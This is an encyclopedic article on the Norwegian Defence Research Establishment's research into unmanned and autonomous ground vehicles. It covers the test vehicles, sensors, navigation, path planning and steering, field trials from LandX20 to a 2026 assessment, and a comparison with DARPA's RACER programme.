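# Unmanned and autonomous ground vehicle research at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI)

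## FFI's aims and its test vehicles

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is the research institute of Norway's defence ministry. Since the mid-2010s it has worked on unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), land vehicles with no one on board. A person drives some of them by remote control. Others are meant to find their own way through forest, snow and rough ground, which is harder and remains an unsolved problem. In *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles*, Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues (2026) judge that FFI's self-driving system is not yet ready for operational use.

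The Norwegian Parliament decided to set up FFI on 11 April 1946. The Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) sets the institute's budget and goals in a yearly letter, such as *Tildelingsbrev FFI 2026*. FFI advises the Armed Forces on what future defence systems should look like, and it owns self-driving vehicles to support this work. According to FFI's *Den autonome framtid* (2019), a magazine-style report for general readers, sound advice on purchases requires close knowledge of the technology, which FFI's researchers gain by building and running vehicles themselves. The vehicles are research platforms, though FFI leaves open the possibility that someone could later develop them into prototypes for military or civilian use.

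The oldest reason for FFI's interest in unmanned vehicles is the safety of soldiers. In an early FFI report, *Ubemannede bakkekjøretøy med sensorpakke*, Eggereide (2006) argued that a small, slow robot like those then used in Iraq, fitted with an explosives detector, could reduce the danger to people who search for mines and roadside bombs. A later example is base protection, which Mathiassen, Hyndøy and colleagues (2019) describe in *Base defence demonstration at Trident Juncture 2018* as tedious and dangerous work that can take many soldiers, round the clock. With the system described in FFI's *Unmanned ground vehicles for the Armed Forces*, soldiers can send a vehicle to inspect whatever set off an alarm.

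The other concern is manpower, because Norway has few inhabitants and a large area of land and sea to watch. In 2019 FFI noted that each unmanned vehicle often still needed its own operator. Taking the driver out of the vehicle protects the driver, but it frees nobody for other work unless the vehicle does at least some of the driving.

### Remote control, autonomy and difficult ground

In teleoperation, a person drives the vehicle continuously, watching it directly or through its cameras. Mathiassen, Baksaas and colleagues (2022), in *LandX20 Experiment Report*, point out that this takes the operator's full attention, so the operator cannot run the rest of the system while driving. Teleoperation through cameras also needs a reliable radio link. According to FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, interference disrupted the links before a winter trial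 in Norway in February 2026, even though nobody was trying to jam them. In autonomous driving, the operator picks a position on a map, and the vehicle computes a path and follows it without further input.

FFI described steps in between, such as a vehicle that steers itself from A to B while the operator looks out for obstacles, and one that does more on its own but needs constant supervision, for safety or because it may need help. FFI wants military vehicles to support every level, so that soldiers can give a vehicle more freedom in simple surroundings and less in difficult ones. It also holds that calling a system "fully autonomous" makes no sense without stating which task it can do alone. This helps in interpreting the trials, where a vehicle may drive itself for a stretch and then need a person to take over.

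Roads make self-driving easier because the surface is firm, painted lines mark the lane, and most things that stick up are things to avoid. In a forest, the vehicle must estimate traversability, which is how easily and safely it can cross each patch of ground. *TerrainNet* (2023), a paper on fast off-road driving, treats traversability as depending on what the ground consists of, its shape, and the abilities of the particular vehicle. Snow gives less grip than dirt. A steep climb can defeat the engine, and a sideways slope taken fast can roll the vehicle over. A large, powerful vehicle can drive over a bush that would stop a small one, so an obstacle map that is right for one vehicle may be wrong for another.

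Vegetation makes dangerous obstacles harder to identify. Tall grass and a rock of the same height have much the same shape in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, although only the rock is a danger. The grass may also hide the rock. Gusland, Torvik and colleagues add in *Imaging radar for navigation and surveillance on an autonomous unmanned ground vehicle* (2019) that rain, fog and smoke impair both lidar and cameras.

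Steering is also difficult, because a tracked vehicle turns by running one track faster than the other, which makes the tracks slip and shear the soil. Mathiassen, Baksaas and colleagues (2021), in *Making the Milrem Themis UGV ready for autonomous operations*, note that this is a problem for the simple motion model many steering programs use, since a vehicle with slipping tracks does not turn or advance as far as the model predicts. Tisland, Baksaas and Mathiassen (2022), in *How extending the kinematic model affects path following in off-road terrain*, also start from the fact that the usual methods rely on assumptions about the ground that fail off road.

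Mathiassen and colleagues describe the 2004 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles over 140 miles (225 km) of dirt roads, trails and rocky ground, organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. None of the 15 finalists completed it, and the best covered 7.4 miles. The next year, five vehicles finished the second race. More than twenty years later, Sven Bjerke, a lieutenant colonel at FFI, considers UGVs good enough to carry supplies on fixed roads or routes. He sees problems when a vehicle has to find its way through terrain and still move fast enough to avoid long exposure to the enemy.

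### Olav, the first self-driving car

Olav, short for Off-road Light Autonomous Vehicle, was FFI's first main test vehicle. In the slides for *Autonomous Systems for Defence Applications*, Smestad (2018) presented it, alongside an unmanned boat named Odin, as a technology demonstrator in an autonomy project that ran from 2015 to 2018. The slides show lidar data from Olav, maps of drivable ground and planned paths. Gusland and colleagues later fitted the vehicle with a radar they had designed, to help it detect obstacles behind vegetation.

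In 2019 FFI stated that Olav could drive autonomously on forest roads and in terrain, in both summer and winter. The statement is in a photo caption that gives no distances or success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably Olav did this. FFI also used Olav in base-defence trials with other unmanned systems and sensors, beginning in June 2016 at Rena, an army camp in eastern Norway. At Trident Juncture, a large military exercise in 2018, the vehicle carried a remote weapon station, a mount that a person aims and fires from a distance using cameras.

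Mathiassen, in *Master assignments in UGV and robotics*, writes that FFI bought Olav in 2015, but according to the description of the vehicle's public code repository, aarhus-robotics' *olav*, it has run autonomously at FFI since 2014. Both dates can be right only if FFI used the vehicle before buying it, which neither source mentions. The 2015 date seems more reliable, because the autonomy project started that year and Mathiassen was a senior researcher at FFI and technical lead for the 2018 base-defence demonstration, while the repository belongs to the vehicle's later users.

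Aarhus University in Denmark acquired Olav, and FFI then released the vehicle's code in 2023. The repository holds the programs that connect the vehicle's devices to other software. The code was heavily rewritten after the release and now differs a good deal from what FFI ran. The rewrite included a move from ROS, a common framework for passing messages between a robot's programs, to its successor, ROS 2.

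### Tor and Siv

FFI bought Olav's successor, Tor, in 2019. Tor and its sister vehicle, Siv, are THeMIS 4.5 vehicles from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. The THeMIS is a low, flat carrier between two tracks. Its drive is electric, with a diesel generator in one track unit and a battery pack in the other.

The operator manual, as quoted in the LandX20 report by Mathiassen and colleagues, lists a top speed of 20 km/h and a maximum slope of 31 degrees, which is a rise of about 60 cm for every metre forward. The vehicle can drive for 0.5 to 1.5 hours on batteries and 10 to 12 hours with the diesel generator, depending on load and terrain. Its range on batteries alone is therefore at most 10 to 30 km. These are the manufacturer's figures, and they don't cover how fast the vehicle can go when software chooses the path.

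FFI uses the two vehicles for different purposes, and Tor is for research on autonomy. FFI tells prospective master's students that the goal is for Tor to get through the forest without human intervention, and that many challenges remain. For this work, FFI's engineers rebuilt much of the vehicle, adding one computer to control it and another, with a graphics processor, to analyse the surroundings. They also fitted a warning light, equipment for a wireless emergency stop, and a gate that keeps loose cargo such as backpacks from hitting the sensors.

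Siv is for manned-unmanned teaming, in which soldiers and unmanned vehicles work as one unit. At FFI's first LandX field experiment, in 2020, Siv was still a standard THeMIS with an added sensor platform. It served as a forward observation post with a radar and cameras. By 2023 FFI was also experimenting with a weapon station on a remotely driven THeMIS.

### Tor's sensors, clock and navigation

Tor's sensors are on a rig at the front of the cargo bed, except for the satellite antennas, which are on the chassis. Mathiassen and colleagues describe the sensors in their 2021 paper and in the LandX20 report.

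| Sensor | What it measures | Use on Tor |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 64 beams | Distances all the way round, up to 16.6° above and below the horizontal | Main source for the map of drivable ground |
| Colour camera, 3.1 megapixels | The view ahead | Shows people how the software interprets the scene, with its map drawn over the picture |
| Two monochrome cameras, 2.3 megapixels each | The view ahead from the left and the right | Depth from the difference between the two pictures |
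| Inertial measurement unit | Acceleration and rotation | Position and heading from moment to moment |
| Satellite receiver | Position on the globe | Corrects the inertial calculation |
| Ground-speed radar | Speed over the ground from 0.1 m/s, accurate to 0.5% | A measure of speed that does not depend on how much the tracks slip |

The lidar and the paired monochrome cameras overlap on purpose. The lidar measures distance more accurately, but the cameras may give a denser picture of what lies ahead. If the lidar's 64 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about half a degree apart and hit a tree trunk 20 metres away at points some 18 cm apart. Combining successive scans as the vehicle drives forward fills these gaps.

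The sensors are useful only if the software has an exact record of where each one was pointing, and when. If the lidar's actual direction is one degree off from the recorded one, a rock 20 metres away appears 35 cm from its true place on the map. In a narrow gap between trees, that error could cause the software to misjudge whether the vehicle fits. FFI's engineers therefore bolted the cameras, lidar, radar and inertial unit to one stiff aluminium bar, 86 cm long. The bar rests on silicone-rubber dampers, so bumps move all the sensors together without changing their relative positions. The team can raise or lower the whole platform over a span of 56 cm, or remove it for laboratory testing.

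Timing errors do the same kind of damage. If Tor is turning at 30 degrees a second and the software matches a lidar scan with a heading that is a tenth of a second old, the scan is off by three degrees and the rock appears about a metre out of place. One time server on the vehicle therefore acts as master clock for the whole system. It takes its time from satellites when their signals are available and otherwise relies on a temperature-stabilised crystal oscillator to stay steady. The inertial unit and the radar cannot timestamp their own measurements, so FFI built a separate unit to do this before the data are passed on.

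Tor's software tracks the vehicle's position by inertial navigation, starting from a known position and adding up the measured accelerations and rotations. This is smooth and fast, but small errors grow. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*, so an error of 0.001 m/s² grows to 1.8 metres in one minute and 180 metres in ten. Satellite positioning limits this error.

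FFI's navigation program is called NavP. The institute has used it for years in HUGIN, an autonomous underwater vehicle it developed with Kongsberg Maritime. HUGIN cannot receive satellite signals under water. On Tor, NavP delivers position and orientation 300 times a second, so at 20 km/h the vehicle moves less than two centimetres between updates. Frequent updates do not guarantee accuracy, because without satellite signals the error grows on land just as it does at sea. The radar on the vehicle is also a navigation sensor, but in the 2021 description NavP calculates position from the inertial unit and the satellite receiver alone.

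The engineers mounted the antennas on the chassis because the rig would have blocked part of the sky, and because antennas in an earlier project had poor reception when placed close to sensors with fast data links.

### The vehicles bought in 2023

In 2023 FFI also acquired UGVs that came with their own driving software. Monzio Compagnoni (2023) reported in the defence magazine Janes that FFI had bought two Vikings from IDV Robotics for tests in extreme weather. The Viking is a six-wheeled diesel-electric hybrid that carries up to 750 kg. Altair's *Norweskie testy pojazdu Viking* (2023) adds that FFI planned to use them to develop techniques and tactics for military logistics. IDV Robotics gives the range as 250 km in hybrid mode and 20 km on electricity alone, but these figures are for a flat road at 20 °C. It lists the lowest operating temperature as −20 °C, and inland Norway can get colder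 than that.

The other purchase was a Mission Master XT, a four-wheeled amphibious vehicle from Germany's Rheinmetall, which arrived in early August 2023. According to Fiorenza (2023), Norway was the model's first customer and planned to test it in logistics. The company's announcement, *Rheinmetall Supplies Norway With a Mission Master XT After Demonstrating its Capabilities* (ASDNews), gives a weight of 2,217 kg, a payload of 1,000 kg and a range of 750 km. Rheinmetall also says that the vehicle crossed icy rivers and climbed slippery banks at −30 °C in Finland that March. These are the seller's own claims, but FFI awarded the contract after a competition with demanding mobility requirements, which counts somewhat in the vehicle's favour.

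Published results are scarce, and FFI appears to have released nothing on how the Vikings performed. Bjerke's *Arctic Strike 2024*, a set of slides on a live-fire experiment in Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, includes the Mission Master XT, which carried an electro-optical sensor. FFI's *Tested new defense technology during Arctic Strike 2024* describes the vehicle's role as an observation post, which finds targets and transmits their positions. The experiment took place in March, so the vehicle worked in an Arctic winter, but in surveillance rather than its planned logistics role. Neither account gives figures on its driving or indicates whether it drove itself to its post or a person steered it there.

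## Mapping, planning and steering tested part by part

Tor is driven by an autonomy stack, a set of programs that together sense the terrain, plan a path and steer the vehicle. FFI described the design in the 2021 paper and the LandX20 report by Mathiassen and colleagues. Part of the design was still a plan, because some of the programs were not yet running on the vehicle.

### From the order to a coarse route

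The operator marks the point in a ground control station, which sends the order to the vehicle in Battle Management Language, a machine-readable format for military orders. On board, the order goes to the Hybrid Autonomy Layer (HAL), FFI's decision module for unmanned air, sea and land vehicles. HAL's upper layer splits a task into a tree of smaller tasks, while its lower layer runs control laws and monitoring at a fixed rate. On FFI's drones, for example, the upper layer splits an order to cover a location into calculating where the sensor should be, flying to that position and aiming the sensor. The program that handles the flight doesn't need to account for the sensor. The plan for Tor at LandX20 used only one task, Move.

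HAL also sets a switch that connects the vehicle to the path follower, to FFI's own remote controller or to an outside control station that complies with a shared standard. The vehicle can therefore drive itself or take a person's commands.

For a Move task, HAL gets a coarse route from a route-planning program called Magellan. Magellan turns existing map data into a network of points joined by short segments, gives each segment a difficulty, and looks for the route with the lowest difficulty. Roads are easiest, so a route may follow a road most of the way and leave it only near the goal. A stored map may show a cliff but not a tree that fell last week, so programs that use fresh sensor data handle collision avoidance.

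### Maps of drivable ground

Warpath is FFI's framework for turning sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. It consists of small processing units that run in parallel and pass results to one another. On Tor, one unit takes in the lidar's distance measurements, and another supplies the vehicle's position and heading at the moment of each measurement. Warpath uses these to build a map of the terrain and a map of obstacles, then combines the two into a grid with a drivability score for each cell. The LandX20 version did not use data from the colour camera in the grid.

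The map is most accurate close to the vehicle, largely because the lidar beams land farther apart with distance. Suppose a level lidar is 1.5 metres above flat ground and has 64 evenly spaced beams. The lowest beam meets the ground about 5 metres away, where neighbouring beams land less than 20 cm apart. At 20 metres they land about 2.5 metres apart, so a ditch could lie between two of them. No beam reaches the ground nearer than about 5 metres, so the map must retain earlier scans of the ground the tracks are about to cross.

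*Warpath ASV* (Larsen, Smestad and Haavardsholm, 2024) explains how the version for FFI's unmanned boats combines measurements over time. Each map cell holds the logarithm of the odds that it contains land rather than water. Zero means no information, and each new measurement adds to the number or subtracts from it. If each lidar return triples the odds of land, three returns raise them from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96%. A false return from a foaming wave has little lasting effect, because later measurements outweigh it. The number also drifts slowly back towards zero, so old evidence counts for less. The LandX20 report describes Tor's map as the same general kind of grid, but doesn't give the rule for updating it.

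Obstacles are easier to identify from a boat than from a land vehicle, because water reflects little of the laser light and most things the lidar detects above it are potential obstacles. On land, the ground and grass also reflect the light, so Tor's software must separate the ground from the things standing on it, then estimate whether the vehicle can drive over them. Distance measurements alone are often not enough to distinguish, for example, tall grass from a rock. The lidar also records the strength of each returning pulse, which depends partly on the material the pulse hit. FFI did not actively use this information at LandX20, but the report mentions it as a future aid to classifying surfaces.

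Radar may also help the vehicle detect obstacles hidden in vegetation, because S-band wavelengths of roughly 10 cm penetrate foliage much better than laser light does. Gusland and colleagues compared S-band radar detections of such obstacles with obstacle maps from Olav's lidar and concluded, from preliminary results, that the radar added to what the vehicle could detect. The 2021 list of Tor's sensors does not include such a radar.

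### Machine learning for terrain and steering

Software that recognised grass, rock and road in images would supply some of the information that distance measurements lack. Little of FFI's work on this is public. In 2018, Smestad showed an example of software classifying a winter road, but gave no accuracy figures. Haavardsholm (2022), in *Situational awareness for autonomous systems*, still listed terrain and road segmentation (labelling each part of an image by what it shows) among possible student projects for FFI's ground vehicles. FFI's 2026 report lists the lack of such terrain classification among the main limitations of the self-driving system.

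Two master's theses at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used neural networks to predict a steering angle directly from sensor data, without first planning a path. In *End-to-end learning and sensor fusion with deep convolutional networks* (2018), one network processes camera images, another processes lidar data, and a third combines their results to predict the steering in off-road and forest terrain. Faxvaag's *Deep Convolutional Networks for Steering an Off-Road Unmanned Ground Vehicle* applied the same idea to dirt roads, with networks trained on recordings of how people steered. In both theses, camera and lidar together gave better predictions than either alone. Both also added a safety check, in which a segmentation network marks the drivable part of the image and the software tests whether the predicted steering angle would keep the vehicle inside it. The check did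 well in the 2018 thesis, but the test set was small.

It is unclear how closely this work was tied to FFI. The thesis summaries don't mention the institute, although Faxvaag's supervisor, Kristin Ytterstad Pettersen, also co-wrote FFI's main paper on path planning. The accuracy results come from test data, where a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next picture. When a network steers a vehicle, each small error shifts the vehicle's position, and the next picture may look unlike anything in the training data.

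### Finding a path the vehicle can drive

In FFI's design for Tor, the motion planner uses the coarse route and the latest map to compute a short, collision-free path towards the next point on the route. Mathiassen identified the method as Hybrid A* in slides for prospective students.

Ordinary A* searches a network of points in which each link has a weight, such as its length, and finds the path with the lowest total weight. For each point it reaches, it adds the weight of the path so far, *g*, to an estimate of the weight that remains, *h*, and it continues from the point where *g* + *h* is smallest. On a grid, this produces straight steps with sharp corners, which a car cannot follow. Hybrid A* includes the vehicle's heading in the search. From each position it tries short arcs that the vehicle could drive, and it records exactly where each arc ends. It uses the grid only to limit the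 amount of work. If two arcs end in the same cell with nearly the same heading, the search keeps the one whose path has the lower total weight.

The usual cost is distance, with penalties for reversing and turning. This leaves out the quality of the ground, so the planner may choose a short cut through soft soil because nothing there counts as an obstacle. *TNS* (2021), a paper on self-driving excavators, describes this problem and gives a simple formula to address it. For a step of length *d*, the cost rises by *k* × *d* + *p*, where *k* is a weight that depends on traversability and *p* is the penalty for reversing or turning. If *k* is 1 on firm ground and 3 in mud, ten metres of mud have a cost of 30 and a 20-metre detour on firm ground has a cost of 20, so the planner takes the detour. If the weight for mud is too low, the vehicle may get stuck, and if it is too high, the vehicle makes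 long detours around ground it could have crossed.

Thoresen, Nielsen and colleagues (2021) present FFI's version, Traversability Hybrid A\*, in *Path Planning for UGVs Based on Traversability Hybrid A\**. It also combines estimated traversability with distance, though its weighting may differ from the excavator formula. On simulated maps, it found more traversable paths than ordinary Hybrid A\*, as expected, since it used information about the ground that the ordinary method ignored.

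The drives in real terrain are more informative. With the planner running in real time, a vehicle drove itself up to 270 metres over rough ground, which tested steering as well as planning. The vehicle was probably Olav, because the paper appeared in February 2021, and in April Mathiassen and colleagues still described the planner as a future addition to Tor. The maximum distance doesn't show how often the vehicle got through.

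A slope that is safe to climb head-on may be dangerous to cross sideways, and a map with a single score per cell cannot show the difference. In *Hybrid Map-Based Path Planning for Robot Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) account for this by including the robot's position and orientation when they estimate traversability. Their planner combines a flat grid with a map of ground heights, because they found it difficult for a method using only one of these to be both fast and safe.

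Tor's planner is meant to replace each path after a few seconds with a new one computed from the latest map. Because the vehicle has moved on, the new path extends further than the old, and Tor should never reach the end of a path. Frequent replanning helps because the map is less reliable at a distance. The software may misjudge something from 20 metres away but identify it correctly from 10, while there is still room to go round it. The faster Tor drives, the less room remains when the new path is ready. If the planner takes three seconds to replace a path, Tor covers 3 metres in that time at 1 m/s, but almost 17 metres at its top speed of 20 km/h.

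### Steering along the path

The path follower receives the path as a list of positions and headings, which it joins with smooth curves. Tor reverses if the next position is behind it and turns on the spot if two positions coincide.

To work out the steering, the program places an imaginary vehicle on the path and calculates how far Tor deviates from it. The sideways error is *y*ₑ and the heading error is *θ*ₑ. Mathiassen and colleagues calculate Tor's turn rate *ω*, in radians per second, as follows:

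ω = w₂ · cos²(θₑ) + ωₙ

w₂ = −k₂ · vₙ · yₑ − k₃ · |vₙ| · tan(θₑ)

Here vₙ and ωₙ are the speed and turn rate of the imaginary vehicle, so ωₙ makes Tor follow a bend even when it has no error to correct. The k₂ term turns Tor towards the path, and the k₃ term turns it parallel to the path. In the tests, k₂ was 0.1 and k₃ was 0.7.

Suppose Tor is 2 metres to the left of a straight path and driving parallel to it at 1 m/s. The heading error and ωₙ are zero, so w₂ = −0.1 × 1 × 2 = −0.2. Tor therefore turns right, towards the path, at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. With the tracks 2 metres apart, the left one runs at 1.2 m/s and the right one at 0.8 m/s.

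As the vehicle turns in, the heading term grows and counteracts the first term, which keeps the approach angle at about 12 degrees or less. According to the equations, a vehicle that never slips would have a sideways error of about 45 cm after 10 metres and 6 cm after 20, and would not overshoot. Both terms are proportional to speed, so this vehicle would trace the same curve at any speed. The method stops working if the heading error exceeds 90 degrees.

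The team first tried the program in a two-dimensional simulation tuned to resemble Tor on an even grass field. On straight lines the errors went to zero, whether the vehicle started on the line or 0.5 or 2 metres to the side. They then tested it on a path of more than 160 metres that included a turn on the spot and a stretch in reverse. The largest sideways error was 0.26 metres, and the largest heading error was about 10 degrees. That is accurate enough for open ground, but not for passing between trees 2.5 metres apart, where a vehicle 2 metres wide has only 0.25 metres to spare on each side.

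The team repeated only the straight lines with the real vehicle, over 30 or 40 metres in a gently rising field with about 10 cm of wet snow. The errors again approached zero, but with more noise, which the team attributed mainly to the navigation system, and the position errors were within that system's margin of error. This is good evidence that Tor could find and hold a straight line in snow at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. The snow test did not include bends, reversing or turns on the spot, and tracked vehicles slip most in sharp turns.

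The tests also showed a weakness in how the program joins positions: the curve could turn suddenly and sharply at the joints, and sometimes at the start or end of a path. On the long simulated path, Tor slowed down at some of these places because its turn rate had reached the limit of 22.5 degrees per second. The team suggested a different setting for the shape of the curves but had not yet tested it.

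Vehicles that steer like cars need their own path-following controllers. In *Evaluation of Two Path Following Controllers for an Ackermann Off-road Vehicle*, Baksaas, Olsen and Mathiassen (2021) tested two in winter and summer conditions. For vehicles that steer like Tor, Tisland and colleagues compared a conventional controller with two that allow for slip. One accounts for the vehicle's actual centre of rotation, which slip can shift from where the simple model assumes it is. The other uses Active Disturbance Rejection Control, which estimates and corrects for the combined effect of slip and other disturbances as the vehicle drives.

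Both new controllers did better than the conventional one in simulated rough terrain. On real, uneven sand all three performed decently, although the new ones stayed closer to the path. Tisland and colleagues therefore recommend the new controllers for rough ground that shifts the centre of rotation considerably, and expect the conventional one to be adequate in moderate conditions. They did not yet know which real conditions would make the conventional controller perform much worse. Better steering may therefore bring only a small gain over much of a route, and it cannot correct errors in the path itself.

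### From separate parts to a whole drive

At the time of the LandX20 report, Mathiassen and colleagues had tested Tor's autonomy modules separately but not together. Separate tests can use clean input for each module. They tested the planner on simulated maps with a known traversability for every patch of ground, and the path follower on a fixed line across an open field. During a whole drive, the planner has to use a map that may show grass as rock, and the path follower gets a new path every few seconds. In the steering tests, the demanded turn rate sometimes jumped at the start of the path, which could happen again with each new path.

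Errors that are harmless separately can also add up. In a gap with 25 cm to spare on each side, the vehicle can tolerate a tree that is 15 cm out of place on the map, or a steering error of 15 cm, but not both in the same direction. Replanning adds another risk, because a small change in the map can switch the preferred route from one side of a tree to the other. If this happens several times during the approach, the vehicle may keep heading for the trunk even though every planned path went safely around it.

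## Trials of the complete self-driving system

FFI planned to have Tor drive itself at LandX20, its field experiment at Rena in September 2020. In the original scenario, a commander in a manned vehicle sends Tor to watch ground hidden behind a wood.

FFI wanted Tor to match what Olav could do, but Tor never drove autonomously at the event. Mathiassen and colleagues mainly blame hardware problems, along with software that the team had not finished integrating and adapting. They don't specify which hardware failed. The pandemic had also slowed development, although postponing the event from before the summer gave the team some extra time.

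At the demonstration, Siv watched the area behind the wood. Siv had no self-driving equipment, so a person must have put it in position.

The failure reveals little about how well Tor's software could drive, because it kept the software from being tested. Two of the programs, HAL and Warpath, also ran on FFI's drones, and the four-drone system worked as intended at the same event. That is evidence in favour of the shared programs, but flying in open air doesn't require judging whether a vehicle can drive over a bush.

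### The LandX trials after 2020

The theme of LandX21 was manned-unmanned teaming, according to *LandX23* (Bentsen, Asak and colleagues, 2024). The paper's overview of the series doesn't mention whether Tor drove itself in LandX21.

Tor drove itself at LandX22 in September and October 2022, but not reliably. In *LandX22*, Mentzoni, Baksaas and colleagues (2024) call the autonomy experiment "partly successful". The sensors Tor used for autonomy had hardware faults, and Tor sometimes had trouble driving. Bad sensor data may have caused some of the poor driving, which a repair could fix. If Tor also had trouble while its sensors were working, the fault was in the software, which takes longer to fix. Mentzoni and colleagues don't distinguish between driving problems caused by the sensors and those caused by the software.

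The scouting task went better. An elevated surveillance sensor detected enemy forces in the exercise, and other units could then engage them. The sensor was probably on Tor, since Mentzoni and colleagues contrast its success with Tor's driving problems. They don't say so explicitly, however, and a tethered drone also supplied video from above at the event. In either case, the success depended on the sensor's view, and a vehicle driven to the same spot by a person would have provided the same view.

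The ground-vehicle work at LandX23 used Siv, which an operator drove remotely. FFI has not publicly released two reports on vehicle trials in 2022 and 2023, but Bentsen and colleagues cite them for lessons about remote driving. FFI's 2026 report is therefore the main public evidence on Tor's self-driving after 2022.

### The system FFI tested for the 2026 report

Thoresen and colleagues describe an autonomy stack with three core parts: perception, motion planning and trajectory tracking, which the path follower handled in the earlier design. The stack is modular, so engineers can improve one part without rewriting the others. A program that recognises terrain types, for example, would mostly affect perception.

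Tor navigates without a path laid out in advance, using its own sensors and a local map of its immediate surroundings. This is harder than following a recorded track, which is known to be passable because a person has already driven it. Tor has to determine whether a possible route, such as a gap between two trees, is a dead end.

The stack also works without precise satellite positioning, because avoiding a tree requires only the tree's position relative to the vehicle. If Tor's calculated position is 5 metres too far north, the software places each tree it detects 5 metres too far north as well, so the gaps between Tor and the trees are still correct. An error that changes while the map is in use causes problems. If it grows by 2 cm a second, a tree that Tor last detected ten seconds ago is 20 cm out of place, which matters in a tight gap.

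A local map can't correct an error in the destination. If the operator marks a point on an ordinary map and Tor's position is off by 5 metres, Tor stops 5 metres from the point. That may be good enough for delivering supplies but not for reaching a narrow bridge. Driving without precise positioning is also less demanding than driving without any satellite positioning, and FFI's summary of the work mentions no test with the signals jammed.

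To measure performance, the team defined benchmark routes ranging from open fields and dirt roads to narrow trails and forests. In an open field, Tor mostly has to hold its course and avoid a few obstacles. On a dirt road, it must also stay within the road's edges. On a narrow trail, small errors in mapping and steering can stop it, and in a forest it must also choose between many possible ways through, some of which are dead ends.

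The team tested the stack at LandX demonstrations and in long-range trials. Long drives are more likely to reveal faults that seldom show up on short ones. For example, a hypothetical vehicle with a 2% chance of getting stuck in each 100 metres would complete a 270-metre drive, the longest in FFI's 2021 planner tests, without help about 95% of the time. It would complete a 5 km drive without help only about 36% of the time.

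### Where Tor succeeded and why it struggled

Tor could navigate open terrain and wide vehicle trails, but it had trouble in dense vegetation and narrow passages. A wide trail leaves room for mapping and steering errors that would cause a collision in a tight gap. FFI's published summary does not include route lengths, success rates or how often a person had to step in, so it is unclear how reliably Tor handled the easier routes.

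One cause that Thoresen and colleagues name is the lack of semantic terrain classification, which would identify the ground and the objects on it. A person would drive straight through ferns leaning over a trail, but software that measures only their height and position may classify the trail as blocked and stop Tor. A height limit would not solve this, because a limit of 80 cm that let Tor drive through ferns would also let it drive into a 70 cm tree stump. The software could also make the opposite mistake and rate a flat bog as excellent ground.

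The system also lacks robust decision making in difficult situations. If a fallen tree lies across a trail, for example, Tor could squeeze past the roots, reverse 40 metres to a fork, or stop and request help from the operator. The motion planner searches only a short distance ahead, so it can't evaluate a detour that starts 40 metres back. Another part of the system has to detect that the trail is closed and record it, or Tor might reverse out, compute a new path and drive back to the same tree.

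FFI also found that randomness influenced Tor's decisions, which made the vehicle hard to predict. For example, the planner might give two gaps between trees nearly equal total costs, 20.1 for the left and 20.2 for the right. On the first run, Tor would go left and get through. If wind then moved a branch and raised the left gap's cost to 20.3, Tor would go right on the second run and into a thicket, even though the order, the starting point and the trees were the same.

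The source of the randomness is unclear. Hybrid A*, the planning method in FFI's earlier design, always returns the same path for the same map, start and goal. If Tor still used it, the variation probably came from the planner's inputs, such as noisy sensor data or a map that was a moment older on one run than on the other. More accurate sensors would reduce this variation but not remove it, because no two runs produce identical measurements. A system could also be designed to keep its first choice until another option is clearly better. This would stop it from switching back and forth during one approach, though the first choice could still differ between runs.

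Unpredictability is a practical problem even when Tor usually gets through. Soldiers working near a vehicle need to know roughly where it will go, and an operator who can't tell which gaps will cause trouble has to watch all of them, which undoes much of the reduction in manpower. Thoresen and colleagues conclude that the current stack is not ready for operational use but is a solid foundation for further research.

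### What repeatable routes add

The original LandX20 demonstration scenario might have lasted close to an hour. FFI's surveillance system would have had to work flawlessly throughout, although it would have been useful for only a short part of that time. FFI therefore switched to a scenario in which two people on foot and a car moved continuously in and out of the sensors' view. This was a reasonable way to show visitors the technology, but a good performance is weak evidence of reliability because organisers choose demonstration tasks to suit the audience and the equipment.

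Benchmark routes make it harder to avoid difficult terrain. They also let the team compare old and new versions of the software on the same ground. Because the routes cover different types of terrain, the team can also see where a change helped. A new version might do better in forest but worse on dirt roads, which an average over all the driving could hide.

Because Tor's decisions involve randomness, the team must repeat each route many times. Suppose Tor gets through a narrow passage in 7 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 after a software change. If its true success rate were still 70%, it would succeed in at least 9 of 10 runs about 15% of the time, so ten runs are too few to be confident that the change helped.

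A fixed route also changes as grass grows, leaves fall and a tracked vehicle flattens the undergrowth with each pass, so the tenth run may be easier than the first. Engineers may also unintentionally adjust the software to the particular trees and bends on the test routes. Occasional runs on unfamiliar ground would show whether this has happened.

The test routes have other limits. FFI's summary classifies them by terrain type and does not mention seasons or other vehicles. A summer result may not hold in snow, and a result for Tor may not hold for a larger vehicle. The routes also have no enemy, who could jam signals, block a trail or fire at a vehicle that stops for a minute to find a new path, so a slow run that succeeds in a trial might count as a failure in combat.

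### RACER and the European Land Robot Trial

DARPA's RACER programme, launched in 2021, also aimed at off-road driving without satellite positioning or a pre-mapped route. In January 2026 DARPA declared the programme's autonomy stack ready to transfer to military and commercial users. The stack combines algorithms, datasets and neural networks, and DARPA intends it to be installable on any vehicle with suitable sensors.

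Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes two trials with the US Army. At Fort Hood in Texas in October 2025, a RACER vehicle much heavier than Tor carried an explosive line charge and autonomously opened a lane through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin in California used light off-road vehicles with the RACER stack for long-range scouting. The exercise was a more realistic test than a demonstration for visitors.

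According to DARPA, RACER's main advance is in perception, where Tor's system lacks terrain classification. The RACER software predicts the ground ahead from what it has learned in earlier driving, and it adjusts its speed and path when those predictions are uncertain. DARPA says adapting the software to a new environment takes about a day, whereas earlier systems often took weeks.

This suggests that the American system is well ahead of Tor, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Inside GNSS reports no success rates or numbers of interventions, and most of the claims come from DARPA. Fort Irwin is in a desert, which has far fewer trees than a Norwegian forest. DARPA designed the stack to move between vehicles, so it could be installed on Tor and run on FFI's benchmark routes, which would be a much better comparison.

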